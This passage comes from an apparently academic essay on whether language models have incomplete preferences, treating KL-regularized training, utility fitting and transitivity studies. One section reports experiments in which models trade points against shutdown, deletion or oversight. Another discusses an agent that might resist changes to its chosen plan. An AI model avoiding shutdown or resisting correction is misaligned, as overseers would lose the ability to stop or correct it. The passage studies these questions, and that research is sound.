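Such models often become less random than their developers want. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a growing body of research in which training on automatically checked answers makes a model's entropy collapse. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, reports that the entropy of a Gemma 4 E4B model trained at β = 0 fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps and stayed low. A small penalty early in training slowed the fall, and accuracy kept improving for longer.

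The penalty doesn't always prevent collapse. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) compares β = 0 with β = 0.005 for models rewarded for their own certainty, and finds that the penalty only delays the collapse. This is a hard case, because rewarding certainty directly encourages low entropy. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) mentions a similar finding, that raising the sampling temperature postpones the loss of entropy but doesn't stop it.

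If the ReToolSQL figures are per-token averages in nats, the fall in entropy is like going from an 86–14 split between two tokens to a 98–2 split. Even when each token is that predictable, whole texts can vary widely. An average of 0.10 over 100 tokens gives a total entropy of 10, equivalent to a choice among about 22,000 equally likely texts. A model can therefore look nearly deterministic token by token and still have threshold gaps between whole answers.

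Without a penalty, the reward also no longer determines how the model chooses among outputs with equal reward. If several proofs earn 1, every mixture of them is optimal. The simple policy-gradient rule favors whichever proof was already more common. Suppose the reference policy writes one correct proof 45% of the time, another 5% of the time, and a wrong one otherwise. The first update raises the common proof's score nine times as much as the rare one's. Continued training can produce a model that almost always writes the common proof. The strict definition comes close to counting this as a preference, although the reward ranks the two proofs equally. The log-ratio also ranks the common proof higher. With the intended penalty, the two log-ratios would be equal at the optimum.

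*Scaling Up RL* periodically resets the reference policy because the KL penalty would otherwise eventually dominate the loss. Comparing the final model with the latest reference therefore shows only the changes since the last reset. When developers lower β during a run, as in *ReToolSQL*, a single β converts the log-ratios into rewards only if the run reaches the optimum for the final β.

### Trading points against shutdown

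We can't tell what a finished model prefers from its training details, so researchers have started to measure its choices directly. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had eight GPT, Claude and Gemini models play a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. In five versions of the game, choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as human oversight, restricted capabilities, shutdown or deletion, with an intensity from 0 to 10. In a sixth version, choosing 2 earned the model free time. The researchers sampled 50 answers at each intensity.

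Intensity had a statistically significant effect on choices in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario. Mikaelson and colleagues found no trade-off in 26 combinations and classified only five as showing coherent trade-offs, because most of the other effects were small or irregular.

Claude Opus 4.1's choices didn't vary with the length of a shutdown, but this lack of a trade-off isn't evidence of a gap in its preferences. A model that always takes 3 points has a complete ranking in which points come first. It may also just be following instructions, since the prompt gives maximizing points as its goal.

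Their classification also treats a gradual change as the strongest evidence of coherent preferences, even though we might find gaps where the change is gradual. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and restricted capabilities, the fitted curve crosses 50% at an intensity of 5.15 and has a slope of −0.72, so the model's chance of choosing 3 lies between 25% and 75% for intensities from about 3.6 to 6.7. At the 75% threshold, it has no preference between taking the third point and avoiding the restriction when the intensity is 4, 5 or 6. If it prefers a restriction of 4 to one of 6, which the experiment didn't test, its lack of preference persists after a souring and counts as a gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched abruptly between intensities 4 and 5 when the penalty was a chance of deletion, so there can be no gap of this kind at the intensities tested.

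The researchers also told models that the round was the last, to test whether they avoided costs only to protect their future scores. GPT-5's response to restricted capabilities was no longer statistically significant, which the researchers regard as partial support for this explanation. But its slope changed only from −0.20 to −0.16, and this version had 10 samples per intensity instead of 50. The smaller sample alone would probably have made the result non-significant.

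As Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge, the models never experienced the costs or the free time. They might therefore choose differently if the software carried out their answers.

### Fitting one utility function

Mazeika and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion in *Utility Engineering* (2025). According to *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026), Mazeika's team had models choose between statements drawn from 510 outcomes, and found that the choices were transitive, stable under repetition, and more coherent in larger models. They fitted the choices with a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome a score, adds random noise, and predicts that the outcome with the higher noisy score will be chosen.

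*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats this kind of measurement with seven recent models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, and four kinds of outcome. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and kind of outcome. The paper then uses the rankings in behavioral experiments and finds that these preferences do not act as incentives.

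A high success rate doesn't rule out gaps. Suppose a model has gaps in 11% of pairs and chooses at random in those pairs. A utility function that correctly predicted all the other choices would still be right 94.5% of the time. If the model settled the gaps by some consistent habit, the success rate could be even higher. In either case, the fitted utility function would rank the options in every pair, so forced choice hides the gaps, as it does with human raters.

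Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether a single ranking with noise could explain such choices. If it can, a model that picks x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, must pick x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The optimal policy in the three-output example meets this condition.

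Researchers asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair within four sets of 50 items: jokes, people whom a runaway car might kill, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They presented the pairs in four wordings and in both orders. In nearly every case, the models violated transitivity more than noise could explain, even when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

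This is consistent with the earlier result that a KL-regularized optimum has no cycles, because that result applies only to outputs for a single prompt. Each question here is a new prompt, and optimal answers to different prompts can form a cycle.

Chawla and colleagues explain the cycles by supposing that a model draws one of several complete rankings each time it answers. The effective number of rankings was 3.9 for GPT-OSS 20B on the car dilemmas. For Gemma 4 31B it was 1.0 on the dilemmas but 3.1 on jokes. A set of rankings resembles the set of utility functions used to represent incomplete preferences. But the choices would look the same if an agent had complete preferences that changed from one answer to the next.

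The factual questions are another reason for caution. Qwen 2.5 14B needed about 4.5 rankings for half-lives, which have only one correct order, so inconsistent knowledge can evidently produce this pattern without any conflict of values. The statistical model also treated answers as coin flips when models refused to choose or said they were picking at random, though some of those refusals could have been the best evidence of gaps in their preferences.

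Ford, Bahk and colleagues also reject a single utility function in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026). They asked six models for numerical judgments about flights, apartments and hotels, such as what a person would pay, and found large and persistent inconsistencies. But the models were judging someone else's preferences, so the results bear more on how well a model can represent a person than on what it would choose itself.

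*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) finds that rewording a prompt can make a preference appear or disappear, even in simple choices between names, cities or numbers. The effect is larger than random variation would explain. Prompts with decisive or judgmental words produced stronger preferences than prompts with aesthetic or psychological ones. An experimenter who used only one prompt could mistake a preference suppressed by the wording for a gap in the model's preferences.

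### Improving one option step by step

Ajayi and colleagues came closest to the sweetening test. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' set and wrote six variations of each, three better and three worse, to make a seven-step ladder. After checking the ladders with people and with another model, they kept 100. They compared every step with 30 fixed statements, asking each question ten times in each order. A ladder passed against a fixed statement if its win rate never fell from one step up to the next.

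| Model | Passed with reasoning off | Passed with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent the models' values are. Reasoning helped all three models, but the largest did worse than the mid-sized one both with and without it.

A model fails this test if it chooses a better version less often than a worse one. This differs from a gap, in which an improvement makes no difference. A model with a gap could pass or fail depending on how it answered when forced to choose. If it always picked the first option, each version would win exactly half its trials and the model would pass. If it flipped a fair coin on every trial, the chance that its seven win rates never fell from one step to the next would be less than 1 in 500. The researchers set the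 temperature to zero, which makes habits like picking the first option more likely than coin flips.

The same data could still help to find gaps. An analyst could look for fixed statements against which the win rate stays near half over several steps, then use the researchers' comparisons between steps of the same ladder to check that the model reliably prefers the higher of those steps to the lower. The analyst would also need to look at the two orders separately to rule out the kind of order effect that Cullen and colleagues found.

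### Whether optimization fills gaps

If a model's preferences have gaps at some point in training, further optimization might remove them. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that any system with the kind of gaps that the sweetening test detects could do better, by its own standards, by committing to complete preferences.

Their example is a pair of friends who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy least and David likes it most, so as a pair they can't rank anchovy against the other two. John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. They may therefore end up with mushroom when those two swaps would have given them pepperoni.

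Wentworth and Lorell propose a random contract. Suppose that in 60 of 100 cases the pair will hold mushroom and be offered anchovy, and in the other 40 they will hold anchovy and be offered pepperoni. Before they know which case they are in, John agrees to accept half of the trades from mushroom to anchovy, and David agrees to accept three-quarters of the trades from anchovy to pepperoni. Each accepts 30 trades, so the pair ends up with anchovy as often as before, but with mushroom 30 fewer times and pepperoni 30 more times. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Whenever the contract's random draw removes both vetoes, the pair has a complete ranking.

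The argument assumes the pair ignore future offers when they trade but consider them when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this is odd, but suggest it fits cases where a designer, evolution or stochastic gradient descent shapes the preferences beforehand.

Petersen replies in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that an agent can avoid such losses by planning ahead, without completing its preferences. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent compares whole plans and never follows one worse than another that was available. If it holds mushroom and knows it can swap for anchovy and then for pepperoni, it rules out keeping the mushroom, because it prefers pepperoni to mushroom. It may stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni, and still has no preference between those two. Petersen proves that agents who follow the rule never end up with an outcome worse than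 another they could have planned for, even under uncertainty.

He also considers whether such an agent would gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete. When unforeseen options appear, its past choices can force it to favor one incomparable option over another. But he proves, under some assumptions, that if the options fall into several groups that the agent can't compare with each other, its choice always remains arbitrary among a set of options that includes at least one from each group.

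A commenter objected that the rule only moves the problem to the start. Once the agent has picked a plan, it acts as if it had complete preferences favoring that plan, and it might resist anyone who tried to change the plan. The commenter argued that, for shutdown, the agent's later behavior matters more than which plans it could have picked. Petersen answered that the initial freedom to pick still shows whether the agent has a gap.

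Neither argument settles what gradient training does. Gradient descent changes a network to raise the training objective, whether or not the agent's current preferences favor the change. Suppose that training often lets an agent swap A for B and then B for A+, an improved version of A, and that A+ earns more than A. Training will discourage the agent from staying with A. The agent could learn to leave A by coming to prefer B to A, or by learning to swap A for B whenever A+ is available afterwards. Both earn the same reward, and they differ only when the agent must choose between A and B with nothing to follow. If training never includes that choice, the reward doesn't determine which of the two the agent learns.

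If training includes the choice, an ordinary reward that gives A and B fixed but different scores will push the agent towards one of them. DReST can avoid this because its scores aren't fixed. Petersen proves that a good choice rule exists, but doesn't prove that training would find it. A KL-regularized optimum can't follow the rule exactly, because it keeps some probability on every plan that the reference policy might choose. For example, suppose A+ earns one unit more than A, β is 0.25, and the reference policy is equally likely to choose a plan ending in A+ or one ending in A. The optimum then favors the A+ plan by about 55 to 1, so it still sometimes chooses A. Neither argument applies to a model that gives a single answer and faces no later choices, because it has no trades to miss.

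### An experiment with known rewards

None of these measurements used a model whose reward and β the researchers had set, so they can't show how either affects a model's gaps. Shah and colleagues trained the same models at four values of β, but they measured accuracy rather than gaps, and their reward only scored answers as right or wrong. A similar experiment could vary β with a graded reward, then use sweetened pairs to test the models for gaps.

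The experimenters would train one starting model at several values of β on prompts that offer a choice between two results. Software would then carry out the model's choice. The reward would be the sum of two qualities of the result, such as speed and thoroughness, on a known scale. Training would subtract the simple log-ratio from the reward to give the penalty the right gradient. Before testing, they would check that β times the log-ratios matched the rewards on the training prompts, since otherwise the nominal β would mean little.

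They would then find new pairs with equal rewards between which the starting model was evenly split, and improve one option by different amounts. If the trained model reached the optimum and generalized perfectly, and the improvement didn't change the starting model's even split, it would pick the improved option this often:

| Improvement in reward | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
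| 0.05 | 73% | 62% | 54% | 51% |
| 0.2 | 98% | 88% | 66% | 55% |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 99% | 84% | 62% |
| 1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 97% | 73% |

At β = 1, distinguishing an improvement of 0.2 from no effect at two standard errors would take about 400 independent choices. The experimenters would present the options in both orders, use several wordings, and test the starting model and a model trained at β = 0. Including a model trained with DReST would help check that the test can detect a wide gap.

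The experimenters should also improve speed alone in some pairs and thoroughness alone in others. If the model compares results on a single noisy scale, improving either quality should produce a preference at the 75% threshold once the improvement adds about 1.10β to the reward. If the model has kept the two qualities separate, it may never prefer a faster result to a more thorough one, however large the improvement in speed. If the gaps are as wide at β = 0.05 as at β = 1, the KL penalty probably doesn't cause them.
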